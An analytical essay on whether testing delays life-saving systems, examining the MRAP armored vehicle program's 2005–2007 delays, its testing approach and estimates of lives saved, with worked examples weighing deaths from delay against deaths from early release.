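# Does slow testing cost lives? The cost-of-delay argument, from armored vehicles to AI

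## What the argument claims and how its two sides are counted

The cost-of-delay argument is about when to release a system that protects people. Its supporters say that during the months spent testing or approving such a system, people die whom it would have saved. Its best-known military example comes from Robert Gates, US defense secretary from 2006 to 2011. On March 16, 2009, Gates learned that a homemade bomb in Afghanistan had killed four American service members in a Humvee, a light military truck, and told his staff, "Find out why they didn't have their goddamned MRAPs yet." The story is from his memoir *Duty*, as reported in Business Insider's *One Quote Shows The Radical Transformation Of The Pentagon Under Robert Gates*. The MRAP, or Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, is a heavy armored truck that the Pentagon had by then been rushing to troops for almost two years.

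Opponents of the argument answer that releasing a system too early also kills people, when a fault that more testing would have found reaches those who rely on it. Each side is counting deaths under a counterfactual, a choice that was available but that nobody took, so those deaths can be estimated but never observed. The same dispute arises over how quickly to approve medicines, deploy self-driving cars and develop artificial intelligence.

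### The vehicles and the purchasing rules

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a homemade bomb, usually planted in or beside a road. By mid-2007, IEDs were causing about 70 percent of American deaths in Iraq, according to *MRAP* (Biden, 2007), a Senate speech by Joe Biden, then a senator. *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2008) describes three ways the blast injures a vehicle's crew. Metal fragments fly through the cabin, a pressure wave damages the lungs and other air-filled organs, and the sudden acceleration throws people against the vehicle or sends force into their bodies through the seat.

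An MRAP reduces all three by sitting high off the ground and by having a V-shaped hull, which deflects a blast from below out to the sides. Representative Duncan Hunter gave USA Today the rule of thumb that a vehicle one foot off the ground takes 16 times the blast of one four feet up, which is the ratio if the force falls with the square of the distance. Biden had the newspaper's investigation printed in the record with the speech. Rhodesia and South Africa were already building mine-resistant trucks with this design in the 1970s.

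In 2005, the Marine Corps chose the up-armored Humvee (M1114), a light truck with factory-fitted armor and a flat bottom, instead of MRAPs. It cost about $191,000, compared with $600,000 to $1 million for an MRAP at 2007 prices. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported, based on experience in Iraq, that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP.

Fielding either vehicle, which means getting it to the troops, takes formal approval as well as money. A large purchase normally cannot start without a requirement, the Pentagon's formal finding that its forces need a capability. In wartime, a field commander can try to bypass the normal purchasing process with an urgent need statement, a formal request for equipment that the mission depends on. Under the Marine Corps rules of 2005, a development command still had to review the statement, work out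 a course of action and present it to a council of senior officers, who decided whether to buy.

Next comes operational testing, in which ordinary users try the system to learn whether it does its real job. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". The U.S. Code's *Title 10* bars a major weapons program from going beyond low-rate production, the small early batches, until the initial round of this testing is complete.

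The law lets the Pentagon send a system into combat before that round of testing is over, but its chief tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, must then send Congress an early fielding report. The director's office, DOT&E, delivered one on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, in fiscal year 2010. The MRAP went through concurrent testing, meaning the Pentagon tested the trucks while factories were building them and troops were driving them. According to DefenceTalk, the program kept to proven technology and based successive orders on progressively more advanced test results. Officials can therefore field a system after some testing without waiting for all of it to finish.

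### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. People are dying of something that the system would prevent.
2. The system works.
3. Testing or caution is what holds it back.
4. Releasing it now would not cause comparable harm.
5. A death from delay weighs as much as a death from early release.

A death from delay is one that an available but withheld system would have prevented. A death from early release is one caused by a fault that more testing would have found before anyone used the system. The argument concludes that officials should release the system now. That conclusion needs all five premises, and a different kind of evidence could refute each one.

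Casualty records, sorted by cause, help show whether people are dying of something the system would prevent. In Iraq, the total number of IED deaths overstated how many the MRAP would have prevented, because some of the bombs were explosively formed penetrators, shaped charges that shoot through a vehicle's side armor. The military's own tests had found the MRAP vulnerable to them. Gates conceded the point at a news conference in June 2007, saying that the large ones could destroy an Abrams tank (Kruzel, 2007, *Gates Urges Faster Production of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles*).

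Showing whether a system works requires a trial or a comparison of like with like. The published comparisons all favor the MRAP, but by different amounts. The Inspector General's "four to five times less likely" means that the truck prevents 75 to 80 percent of deaths and injuries. Gates (2008), in *Remarks to the Heritage Foundation*, put its casualty rate at a third of the Humvee's, a reduction of 67 percent. A Marine general told USA Today that Marines in armored Humvees were twice as likely to be badly wounded as those in MRAPs, which implies a reduction of 50 percent. The three men probably counted different injuries, and none of their figures comes from a trial, because commanders decided which units got MRAPs and what those units did with them. Such figures can also go out of date when the enemy changes tactics. After the Pentagon armored the sides of Humvees, insurgents began burying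 bombs in the road to attack the vehicle's vulnerable flat floor.

Finding out whether testing is what delays a system requires looking at that program's history, but the general record does not fit the argument well. DOT&E (2014) reviewed 115 weapons programs with delays of six months to 15 years. Problems in running the tests contributed to the delay in 26 of them, or 23 percent, and DOT&E found no program in which they were the only reason. The most common contributor was a performance problem that the tests had revealed. DOT&E was judging its own kind of work, but an outside review agrees with it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) that the oversight of operational testing had caused only limited increases in cost and schedule.

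Still, the DOT&E finding is less conclusive than it seems. Suppose a test turns up a bad axle and the repair takes eight months. The tester blames the axle for the delay, while a commander who would gladly have taken the truck as it was blames the test. If the axle would have needed the same repair after release, the tester is right, because the test only moved the repair to an earlier date. But if troops could have used the truck despite the fault, the commander is right that caution kept it from them for eight months. In a speech excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Saturday Twofer With Secretary Gates* (2008), Gates named three failings of leadership, not including testing, behind the MRAP delay and other shortcomings in support for the troops: too little urgency, peacetime habits, and a belief that the war would soon end.

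Accident reports and test results help show whether early release would do comparable harm. MRAPs are tall and heavy, and they tip over. *MRAP Rollover Training Simulator Saves Lives* (Freeburg, 2009) cites Army statistics of 144 rollovers without enemy action from November 2007 through March 2008. That is about one a day, enough for the Army to build a trainer that teaches crews to get out of an overturned truck. These statistics cover accidents rather than deaths, and a comparison with the Humvee would require knowing how often Humvees rolled over on the same roads.

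The premise that the two kinds of death weigh the same is a moral claim, so no casualty figure could refute it. People dispute it with arguments about responsibility and consent, most fully in debates about medicines.

### What a delay costs

The size of the loss follows from three numbers. Let *h* be the number of people who die each year without the system, *e* the fraction of those deaths it prevents, and *t* the number of years by which its arrival slips. Then

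deaths from delay ≈ *h* × *e* × *t*.

A delay loses as many lives when a system is rolled out gradually as when it reaches everyone on its first day. In an invented example, 100 people die each year and a system could prevent half of those deaths, or 12.5 every three months at full coverage. It covers a quarter of the people at risk in its first three months, half in the next three, then three quarters, then everyone. If the whole rollout starts three months late, every stage arrives three months later, and by the time the system covers everyone for a full three months, it has prevented 12.5 fewer deaths than it would have if it had started on time.

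| Quarter | Deaths prevented, on time | Deaths prevented, three months late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.125 | 0 | 3.125 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| 3 | 9.375 | 6.25 | 3.125 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 9.375 | 3.125 |
| 5 and after | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

The losses add up to 12.5, which is 100 × 0.5 × 0.25. A slower rollout would spread the same 12.5 over more quarters. In general, if *r*(*s*) is the share of people covered *s* years after the planned start, a delay of *t* years replaces *r*(*s*) with *r*(*s* − *t*), which moves the curve to the right by *t*. The area between the two curves is exactly *t* once both reach full coverage. If the rollout levels off at a lower share of the people at risk, the loss shrinks in proportion.

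The table also shows that the loss occurs only once. From the fifth quarter on, the late program does as much good as an on-time one would have. A three-month delay loses three months of benefit in total, and counting that loss again every year is a mistake.

Politicians tend to quote the product as a monthly rate. "For every month we delay, scores of young Americans are going to die," Gates said in June 2007, according to Kruzel. UPI (2007), relaying USA Today, attributed the same sentence to a letter that Biden and another senator, Kit Bond, had sent to Gates. Biden told the Senate that July that IEDs had killed 309 Americans so far that year and that MRAPs would have prevented 67 to 80 percent of those deaths, or 207 to 247. Over six months that is 34 to 41 a month. "Scores" means at least 40, and only the top of that range reaches 40. These figures are also correct only if all 309 would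 have been riding in an MRAP when the bomb went off.

### Lasting and temporary needs

All of this assumes that *h* stays constant until the late rollout has caught up. That is reasonable for a lasting need, such as a treatment for heart disease, because people will be dying of heart disease for decades and a three-month delay removes only a small part of the total benefit. But in a war, the danger can end before the system is fully in place.

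If the danger in the table disappears after two quarters, the on-time program will have prevented 9.375 deaths and the late one 3.125. The loss of 6.25 lives is smaller than the formula predicts, but it is two thirds of the deaths the system could ever have prevented. With a six-month delay, the system would have prevented none. When a danger is short-lived, whether the system is worth having depends on when it arrives, because full coverage later can't make up for the delay.

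The same delay also causes more deaths at some times than at others. CENTCOM (2008) reported that violence in Iraq had dropped by 80 percent by September 2008. If deaths in the invented case fell in that proportion, from 100 a year to 20, a three-month delay in fielding a system that was ready for everyone would cause 2.5 deaths instead of 12.5.

Pentagon officials openly disagreed about which kind of need the MRAP met. Gates wrote in *Duty* that most people there expected the war to end soon and the trucks to become surplus. The passage appears in Breaking Defense's *Gates on Gates* (2014), a hostile review that sides with the skeptics and faults Gates for spending at least $50 billion on a vehicle of limited later use. General James Conway, the Marine commandant, supported the program but could not say what the Corps would do with the trucks in five or ten years, beyond shrink-wrapping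 them and parking them on asphalt. Gates replied in May 2008 that the need for such a vehicle "won't go away", since America's most likely enemies had settled on IEDs and suicide bombs, and that the money would be well spent even if the need did disappear.

If officials expect a war to end within a year, it makes sense not to order a truck that takes a year to arrive. But if the war continues and they make the same forecast every year, they end up delaying the truck for several years without ever having decided to.

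How long a danger lasts also affects how much quality is worth waiting for. In a September 2008 speech, Gates contrasted the "99 percent solution in years" that ordinary weapons programs seek with the "75 percent solutions in months" that the current wars required (Armchair General, *Secretary of Defense Robert M. Gates’ Speech, September 29, 2008*, 2008). Gates was speaking loosely, but suppose the percentages were the fraction of deaths prevented, and the better system came three years after the rougher one. If the danger lasts *T* years after the rougher system arrives, that system prevents 0.75 × *T* years' worth of deaths and the better one prevents 0.99 × (*T* − 3). The better system prevents more deaths only if the danger lasts more than about 12.4 years. If the budget allows, buying the rougher system first and replacing it later prevents more deaths than buying either one alone.

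### What a test buys

The other side of the account has three numbers as well:

deaths a test avoids ≈ chance of a serious fault × chance the test finds it × deaths the fault would cause before users discovered it.

An upgrade to the Cougar, one of the MRAP models, is a small example of how testing can save lives. The Marine Corps was fitting the trucks with a kit to help crews get out after an attack. Live-fire tests, in which testers set off real explosives against the vehicle, exposed weaknesses in the redesigned doors. DOT&E reported that the Marine Corps fixed the design and showed in further tests that the fix worked. No one knows how many lives that saved. The crews those doors might have trapped don't appear in casualty records, and no record shows which of the people killed in Humvees would have lived in an MRAP.

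In the invented case, 100 people die each year and half of those deaths are preventable, so a three-month test causes 12.5 deaths through delay. Assume also that the system has a 20 percent chance of a serious fault, that the test would catch such a fault 80 percent of the time, and that an uncaught fault would kill 100 people before anyone traced it. The test then prevents an expected 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 deaths. It is worth running because it prevents 3.5 more deaths than the delay causes.

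If the chance of a fault is 10 percent instead of 20 and nothing else changes, the test prevents 8 deaths but the delay still leads to 12.5, so the test no longer saves lives overall. The break-even point is a little under 16 percent. Extending the test from three months to four would also reverse the result at the original 20 percent, because the delay would then lead to almost 17 deaths.

That sensitivity is a serious problem for both camps, because the chance of a fault is usually the number they know least about. Deaths from the existing danger can be counted, and the preventable fraction can be estimated from trials or field comparisons. But hardly anyone can say whether a new system's chance of a serious hidden fault is 20 percent or 10, and confident advocates of either speed or caution have often just assumed a value. DOT&E's 115 programs don't help in estimating it, because the office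 picked them for being late, and late programs are more likely than others to have had something wrong with them.

Releasing a system at once and testing it while it is in use can lead to fewer deaths than either testing it first or releasing it untested, provided that faults kill slowly enough. In the original example, releasing the system untested leads to 20 expected deaths, which is the 20 percent chance of a fault times the 100 deaths it would cause. Testing first results in 16.5, with 12.5 from the delay and 4 from faults that the test misses. Suppose instead that officials release the system at once and run the same three-month test alongside, and that a fault would kill 30 of its 100 victims before the test ended. Expected deaths are then 0.2 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100), or 8.8. If the fault killed 90 of the 100 in those three months, the figure would be 18.4, and testing first would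 be safer.

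## What held up the MRAP

Auditors and researchers have reconstructed the MRAP's history almost month by month. Marine commanders in Iraq formally requested 1,169 of the trucks on February 17, 2005. Factories did not deliver more than 1,000 in a single month until December 2007, about 33 months later. Testing can explain at most four of those months. For the first 21, the Pentagon had no program to buy the trucks in quantity.

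### Gates's complaint

In *Duty*, Gates recalls proposing at a meeting on May 2, 2007, that the Pentagon rush to buy thousands of MRAPs, and writes that "not a single senior official" backed the idea. He made the trucks the department's top purchasing priority that same day. Gates blames the "largely nameless and faceless people" of a huge bureaucracy who, like the leaders above them, would not give up their existing plans (both passages printed in Newsweek, 2014).

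Gates attributed the delay to money and peacetime habit. According to a Daily Times column on his memoir, he held that the services were reluctant to buy MRAPs because the trucks would leave less money for their longer-term programs. In a 2008 speech excerpted by Small Wars Journal, he said that "important elements of the Defense Department weren't at war". That September, in the speech on "75 percent solutions", he asked why the Pentagon had needed to go outside its normal channels to get such equipment to the troops, as Armchair General reported. Many listeners took the speech as an attack on his predecessor, Donald Rumsfeld. In Time's view, its main target was the Pentagon bureaucracy, which Rumsfeld had also attacked in a speech on September 10, 2001.

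None of these complaints concerns testing. When Gates looked for ways to save time in June 2007, the delays he found came after production. Workers needed 30 days to fit each truck with communications equipment, and shipping the truck to the troops took another 30. Gates told reporters that this was unacceptable and that industry officials had already cut about a week, Kruzel reported.

Other people involved dispute how much credit Gates deserves. A reviewer for Breaking Defense (2014) wrote that very few Pentagon leaders opposed buying some MRAPs, and that they argued over how many to buy and at what cost. This is compatible with the memoir, since Gates was proposing to buy thousands. Congress had also acted before Gates did. *Duty* records, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that on March 28, 2007, Biden offered an amendment adding $1.5 billion for the trucks, which the Senate passed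 98 to 0. Marines had been asking for MRAPs for two years by then, as one of them pointed out at Gates's book signing at the Pentagon.

### Gayl's charge

That Marine was Franz Gayl, a retired major who had become a civilian science adviser at Marine Corps headquarters and had served in Iraq in 2006. In January 2008, Gayl completed the *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study*, which accused the Corps' development command of failing the troops. He argued that its staff did not act on the 2005 request because they saw the MRAP as a threat to the limited funding for vehicle programs they already had under way. He concluded that the delay had led to unnecessary casualties.

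The charge rests on what the staff wrote and discussed in spring 2005. According to Gayl, the working group that considered the request worried mainly about funding. Its members did not discuss the risk of letting casualties continue, and they favored folding the request into existing programs, including early work on a successor to the Humvee. The command also wanted vehicles that could travel inside the Corps' new tilt-rotor aircraft and aboard its supply ships, but MRAPs were too big and heavy for either.

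Gayl had access to many of the documents, but his superiors had ruled out interviews or written questions to anyone in the development organizations, so in his case study he inferred their motives from the documents. He was hardly neutral, since he had advised the command in Iraq that asked for the trucks again in 2006. According to Newsweek, Gayl lost his security clearance after he took the matter to Congress and the press, and Marine leaders tried to suspend him without pay. But the assistant commandant, the Corps' second-ranking officer, took the allegations seriously enough to request an outside audit.

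### How the first request died

Auditors for the Department of Defense Inspector General interviewed 68 people. They found no evidence of criminal negligence, one of the allegations, but they did find that the development command had failed to follow its own procedures.

The Marine Corps office that buys equipment had started early, after receiving a draft of the request in November 2004. In December it asked industry what was available, and it identified nine possible suppliers. Under its draft plan, the office would accept a truck that met 75 to 90 percent of the need, rely on earlier testing at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, and begin fielding trucks by March 2006, so it did not expect a long test program to delay the first trucks.

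The development command received the signed request on February 22, 2005. Its working group discussed the cost, the upkeep, whether such a heavy truck suited a force meant to travel light, and whether a "100-percent solution" existed. Members also raised the breakdowns of the few Cougars already in Iraq. At the end of March, the group sent its commander, Lieutenant General James Mattis, a paper with options. The latest surviving version recommended buying a limited number of MRAPs immediately.

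In June, General Michael Hagee, the commandant, decided to replace every Humvee in the war zone with the up-armored model. The general commanding Marine forces in the Pacific replied that the Corps needed MRAPs as well. On August 8, the working group told the council of senior officers that the MRAP request was proceeding without problems, but the command did nothing more with it. The group never prepared the proposal that the council was supposed to vote on, and without an approved request the buyers dropped their plan.

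Nobody could tell the Inspector General's auditors who had decided this. Hagee said the Humvee order was never meant to stop work on MRAPs. Mattis recalled directing that the work continue and did not know why the group had failed to produce a proposal. Some of the command's staff believed the Pacific headquarters had downgraded the request to non-urgent, but that headquarters had no record of doing so and doubted it had the authority. On November 7, 2006, an information technology specialist closed the file.

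The auditors concluded that Hagee's choice of the Humvee had apparently deterred the command from finishing its review. Gayl's explanation, that the staff were protecting other programs, fits the same facts. Nobody wrote down a reason, so the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be. Either way, the request failed before there was anything to test.

### Where the 33 months went

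The second attempt bypassed the development command. In July 2005, the Joint Staff, which serves all the armed forces, had opened a new channel for urgent requests. The Marine-led headquarters in western Iraq used it to request 185 MRAPs on May 21, 2006, a year before Gates began pushing for the vehicles, and asked for 1,000 more in July. A participant writing in Small Wars Journal gives much of the credit to Major General Anthony Jackson, who was convinced of the MRAP's value after riding one across a minefield in Afghanistan.

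The Pentagon approved the 1,185 trucks, and a joint program for all the services began in November 2006 with a contract for one maker, Force Protection. Nine makers received contracts on January 26, 2007. The table divides the whole period by what was delaying the trucks. It is based on the Inspector General's chronology and, for 2007, on production and test records in GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008).

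| Period | Months | Main obstacle | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2005 | 6 | The development command was reviewing the request | None |
| August 2005 to May 2006 | 9 | Nobody was working on the request | None |
| May to November 2006 | 6 | Officials were approving the new requests and arranging a contract | None |
| November 2006 to January 2007 | 2 | The Marine Corps was selecting more makers | None |
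| January to May 2007 | 3 | Makers were starting production, and the Pentagon had set aside little money | First phase began in March |
| May to December 2007 | 7 | Factories were expanding | Ran alongside production |

The first phase of testing ended by June 2007. If every day of that phase had delayed the trucks, it would account for four of the 33 months, or 12 percent. The true figure is lower because the Marine Corps ordered 280 trucks from Force Protection without waiting for those tests and ordered hundreds more from other makers while testing continued.

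The longest single interval was the nine months when nobody worked on the request. The successful attempt still took almost six months to get from the first new request to a contract, through a channel that the Joint Staff had created to meet urgent needs in days, weeks or months.

The same program can be an example of either delay or speed, depending on the starting date. In November 2009, Gates called it the first major defense program since World War II to go "from concept to full-scale industrial production in less than a year", according to Government Executive's *Gates* (2009). That is roughly true counting from the start of the joint program in November 2006, but the concept was more than 30 years old.

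The start of the delay could be dated even earlier, to about a decade before the Marines' request. The Inspector General found that mines had caused 70 percent of American vehicle losses in Vietnam and 60 percent in Somalia. After Somalia, a 1994 Army report recommended that troops cross unsecured areas only in mine-resistant vehicles, and in April 2002 an Army study examined the Cougar and several of its rivals. The Pentagon bought only a handful of these vehicles before invading Iraq, and testing again had no part in the delay.

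### A requirement nobody owned

*MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009) concluded that the immediate cause of the delay was the requirements process, rather than the acquisition system, which develops, tests and buys what the requirements process has approved. Gates had often blamed the purchasing bureaucracy in general, but the paper argued that reforming acquisition would not address the cause.

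They also ruled out ignorance of what the trucks could do as the cause of the delay. Throughout the war, American experts recommended MRAPs and armored cars for Iraqi forces facing the same bombs. The officials in charge of requirements did not think such vehicles suited the American military, and the Marine Corps chose to wait for a future vehicle that would combine better protection with better mobility. This was a kind of caution, and it comes closer than testing does to what the cost-of-delay argument describes. But these officials held back because they wanted a better truck and did not want to pay for both, not because they feared the MRAP would hurt its crews.

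Organizational boundaries made this worse. The Pentagon had a unit devoted to defeating IEDs, with a budget that grew to more than $3 billion a year, but it had no authority to buy vehicles. It also preferred to stop bombs before they went off. Lamb and colleagues report that some of its members were dismissive of commanders who wanted, as one put it, to "place a cocoon around the soldier".

The services also lacked money for the trucks, even after approval. On March 13, 2007, four months after the joint program began, General Robert Magnus of the Marine Corps told a House committee that MRAPs could cut casualties by perhaps two-thirds. He and General Richard Cody of the Army said the trucks were an "unfunded requirement", a recognized need that the services had not budgeted for. Cody said the Army had a valid requirement for only 335 when it prepared its request for the next year's war funding.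 Representative Gene Taylor interrupted, "But we are getting back to that word requirement." After Gates intervened in May, the Pentagon's requirements council approved 7,774 trucks and then 15,374.

### The Marine Corps' defense

The Marine Corps answered that in 2005 it chose the best protection it could get. By September 2004, the Army's up-armored Humvee line was producing 400 a month. MRAP makers had no comparable production line. In May 2005, the Corps ordered 122 bomb-disposal Cougars for several services from Force Protection, and the company took 13 months to deliver them. At that rate, about nine a month, 1,169 trucks would have taken more than ten years.

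The Inspector General accepted that the capacity did not exist but replied that industry would have built it if the Pentagon had approved and funded the request. The 2007 deliveries support this. According to GAO, monthly deliveries rose from 64 trucks in May to 1,189 in December. In October, about nine months after the nine contracts, total deliveries passed the 1,169 trucks the Marines had first requested. Humvee production had also needed building up. In August 2003, according to Lamb and colleagues, the line made only 51 up-armored vehicles a month.

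A 2005 order might still have been filled more slowly than the 2007 orders were. By 2007 the program had a priority rating that put its contracts ahead of other work, extra money to expand steel and tire production, and a waiver allowing steel from more countries. Even so, four of the nine makers failed to deliver on time or to meet the requirements. If a contract signed in August 2005 had been filled as fast as the January 2007 contracts, the 1,169th truck would have left the factory around May 2006, the month commanders in Iraq had to ask again. Without the later money and priority, it would have come later, though very probably before October 2007.

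The capacity argument also treats the two vehicles as alternatives. By Gayl's account, the 1,169 MRAPs would have replaced only a quarter to a third of the Marines' Humvees in western Iraq, on the most dangerous missions, and the Marines would have used up-armored Humvees for the other missions. Hagee could have ordered Humvees for immediate use and MRAPs for the following year.

Statements by Dennis Hejlik, the general who signed the 2005 request, support the Corps against its critics. In July 2007, he wrote that choosing the up-armored Humvee had been the correct response to the threat at the time. He later told the auditors that the request had anticipated the enemy's next move, and that he had expected MRAPs within two to five years. By that standard there was barely a delay, because the first trucks under the nine contracts arrived in February 2007, two years after the request. But the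 Inspector General pointed out that the request described an immediate need and gave it the top priority. The wartime request is better evidence of what the troops were asking for than what Hejlik recalled after the decision had become a scandal.

### How the Pentagon tested the trucks

Once officials wanted the MRAP, they arranged the testing to delay the program as little as possible. The Navy official responsible for the purchase ordered the program to move as fast as it could without skipping any required step, and its managers used concurrent testing to do so.

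The contracts made this affordable. The government could order up to 4,100 trucks a year from each maker but committed to buying only four from each, enough to start blast and driving tests. Across the nine makers, that was a commitment of 36 trucks. One maker could not supply its test trucks on time and another's fell short of the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps ended both contracts. It then ordered 395 trucks from five of the remaining seven makers and placed larger orders as results came in. Program officials told GAO that they also weighed cost, production rates and the quality of each factory's work.

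The tests became harder in stages. In the first stage, which began in March 2007, testers checked blast protection and basic driving, and a few users tried the trucks. The second added radios and other mission equipment, more miles, and the full level of explosive threat the trucks had to withstand. In the third, testers used the more powerful weapons then appearing in Iraq and drove each vehicle 12,000 miles. Operational testing started in late 2007, after the Marine Corps had ordered thousands of trucks, and the Corps ordered thousands more before it ended.

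Testers checked blast protection first, before anyone placed a large order, because people would die if a truck failed to stop a blast. They left much of the endurance testing for later, accepting that some reliability and handling problems would reach the troops and need fixing in the field. The program also bought 110 trucks from two makers but never fielded them, because the first phase of tests exposed several problems with them. Those trucks were less than 1 percent of the 14,173 ordered by mid-2008.

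The director of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) wrote in its *FY 2010 Annual Report*, "Rapid fielding does not mean we bypass testing." The director added that testing had shown some MRAPs needed improvements, which followed quickly, and that testers had used the experience to look for weaknesses earlier in the next model, a lighter MRAP for Afghanistan.

Other programs could copy only part of the MRAP approach. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) judged the approach successful and credited it partly to proven technology, minimal requirements and competition among makers, all of which might work elsewhere. It did not consider the top priority rating or the emergency funding practical to extend to other programs, since they cannot all have top priority. Proven technology matters most for the cost-of-delay argument. The Pentagon could order trucks before it finished testing them because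 armies had been driving vehicles of this design over mines since the 1970s.

### What delays other weapons

The MRAP alone can't show whether testing delays weapons in general. DOT&E's *FY 2011 Annual Report* describes a study of 67 programs that had fallen seriously behind schedule or gone far over budget. In 56 of them (84 percent), the weapon performed poorly in tests. Only eight (12 percent) lost time to problems conducting the tests, such as an unavailable range or faulty instruments. DOT&E's 2014 review of 115 late programs grew out of this study.

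The test was the sole cause of delay in just one case. In that case, the Army postponed the trial of a digital command system for a year because it had sent the unit assigned to run the trial overseas. The satellite version of the system still went to the troops on schedule.

The Pentagon's acquisition chief, whose side of the department had been complaining about testing, commissioned a separate study that also found that tests do not cause major delays. The study team, writing about weapons programs in general, was much harsher about requirements, concluding that "the requirements process is broken". Lamb and colleagues had blamed the same process for delaying the MRAP.

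DOT&E also calculated the cost of operational testing for 78 programs. It averaged 0.65 percent of total acquisition cost and exceeded 1.5 percent in only seven programs. Testing therefore adds little to the cost of most programs, but it can still take a long time.

A more serious gap in the study of delays is that DOT&E measured each delay against the program's most recently published schedule. If a schedule set aside a year for testing and the tests took a year, the study recorded no delay. Someone who needed the weapon would still have waited that year, and that wait counts in the cost-of-delay argument. The study therefore shows that testing rarely makes programs later than planned, but it can't show how much sooner they would finish if planners allowed less time for tests.

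For the MRAP, that gap hardly matters, because the program had no separate testing period before production. If Congress had abolished operational testing in January 2005, the Marines' request would still have stalled that August. Requiring senior officers to vote on it could have saved a year or more, if they had voted yes. Gates was right that the bureaucracy kept the trucks from the troops, but the case doesn't support releasing an unproven system with less testing, because the MRAP's designers had shown decades before the Pentagon's order that the basic design worked.

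The reforms that followed addressed how requests were decided rather than how vehicles were tested. In July 2008, the Marine Corps began requiring its development command to send every urgent request to the council of senior officers for a decision. Congress ordered a study of the whole urgent-needs system, including how to get each request to someone who could approve it within 60 days. The 2005 request had already waited 172 days when the council was told there were no problems.

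## How many lives the MRAP saved, and how many the delay cost

In 2011, the Pentagon's MRAP program office estimated that the trucks had saved as many as 40,000 lives. Even if correct, that figure would not measure how many people died because of the delay. It depends on attacks on MRAPs, most of which happened from late 2007 onward, while the deaths from delay depend on the attacks of 2005 to 2007, when almost everyone rode in other vehicles. Even if the MRAP saved very few people in Iraq in 2009, when there were fewer attacks, it could have saved hundreds had it arrived in 2005.

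By a rough calculation from the published casualty figures, a two-year delay caused about 245 American deaths in Iraq. Other reasonable inputs can give estimates from about 30 to about 555.

### Survivors and lives saved

The program office credited the trucks with saving 10,000 lives in Iraq and 30,000 in Afghanistan. It based these figures on the number of attacks and the number of troops inside the vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (2011), a briefing for Congress. The briefing also cites a newspaper interview with Gates from that June, which suggested that the MRAP was ten times safer than a Humvee in a bomb attack.

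These two claims are hard to reconcile with the casualty record. If an MRAP is ten times safer than a Humvee, then for every person who dies in an MRAP, nine others survive who would have died in a Humvee. If MRAPs had saved 40,000 people, more than 4,400 would have died inside them. Lamb and colleagues count 4,221 American deaths in Iraq from all causes between March 2003 and December 2008, most of them before MRAPs arrived in large numbers.

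One way to reach a total like 40,000 is to count everyone who survives an attack in an MRAP as a life saved. In May 2008, the Pentagon put the casualty rate at 6 percent for MRAPs and 22 percent for up-armored Humvees. If those are rates per person attacked, 94 of every 100 troops in bomb attacks on MRAPs would escape injury. In Humvees, 78 would have escaped injury, so the MRAPs would have prevented 16 casualties.

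Most of those 16 would have been wounded rather than killed. About 8 percent of the Army's combat casualties in Iraq were killed in action, according to figures from Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*. At that rate, the trucks saved one or two lives per 100 people attacked. Counting all 94 survivors as lives saved would overstate the number about seventyfold.

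In March 2011, a bomb later estimated at 250 pounds went off under an MRAP in Afghanistan that was carrying five soldiers, an interpreter and a reporter. All seven lived. "That truck saved our lives," the reporter wrote in Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate*. Someone inside would naturally think so, and the truck may well have saved some or all of them. But a count of seven lives saved is correct only if all seven would have died in a Humvee.

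A senior defense official soon said that the 40,000 had been overstated, and new data put the lives saved in Afghanistan at more than 2,000, according to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. The new number is about a fifteenth of the earlier Afghan figure. Gates responded that nobody could determine how many lives the trucks had saved, but said in the same statement that they had saved thousands.

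### What the survival ratios measure

Most other estimates compare people in attacked MRAPs with people in attacked Humvees. Converted to a common scale, they range from one half to more than nine tenths.

| Who gave the figure | Comparison with an armored Humvee | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Marines in western Iraq, 2007 | Half as likely to be badly wounded | 50% |
| General Robert Magnus, 2007 | Casualties lower by up to two-thirds | 67% |
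| Pentagon briefing, 2008 | Casualty rate of 6 percent against 22 percent | 73% |
| Inspector General, 2008 | Four to five times less likely to be killed or injured | 75–80% |
| Interview with Gates, 2011 | Ten times safer | 90% |
| Ashton Carter, 2012 | 14 times more likely to survive | 93% |

Carter, then deputy defense secretary, cannot have meant literally that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion. That would mean no more than 7 percent of troops in Humvees survived one, but the Pentagon's own figures put the Humvee's casualty rate, including the wounded, at 22 percent, so at least 78 percent survived. In the table, the claim is interpreted as one fourteenth the risk of death. General Magnus gave two conflicting figures in the same testimony. He also called MRAPs "up to 400 percent more effective" than armored Humvees, which would make them five times as effective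 and prevent 80 percent of casualties.

The size of the reduction also depends on whether casualties are counted per attack or per person. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an early comparison that found less than one injury per attack on an MRAP and an average of two casualties per attack on other vehicles, a reduction of more than half. The reduction per person is larger, because a Humvee carries four people and an MRAP carries six or more. If the vehicles were full, the risk to each person fell from one in two to less than one in six, a reduction of at least two-thirds.

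The early results also came from few trucks doing unusual work. Marines had about 100 MRAPs in the province, mostly for disarming bombs. They reported no deaths in more than 300 attacks on the vehicles, according to the newspaper investigation that Biden had printed in the Senate record. Even so, the true rate could have been as high as one death per 100 attacks, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

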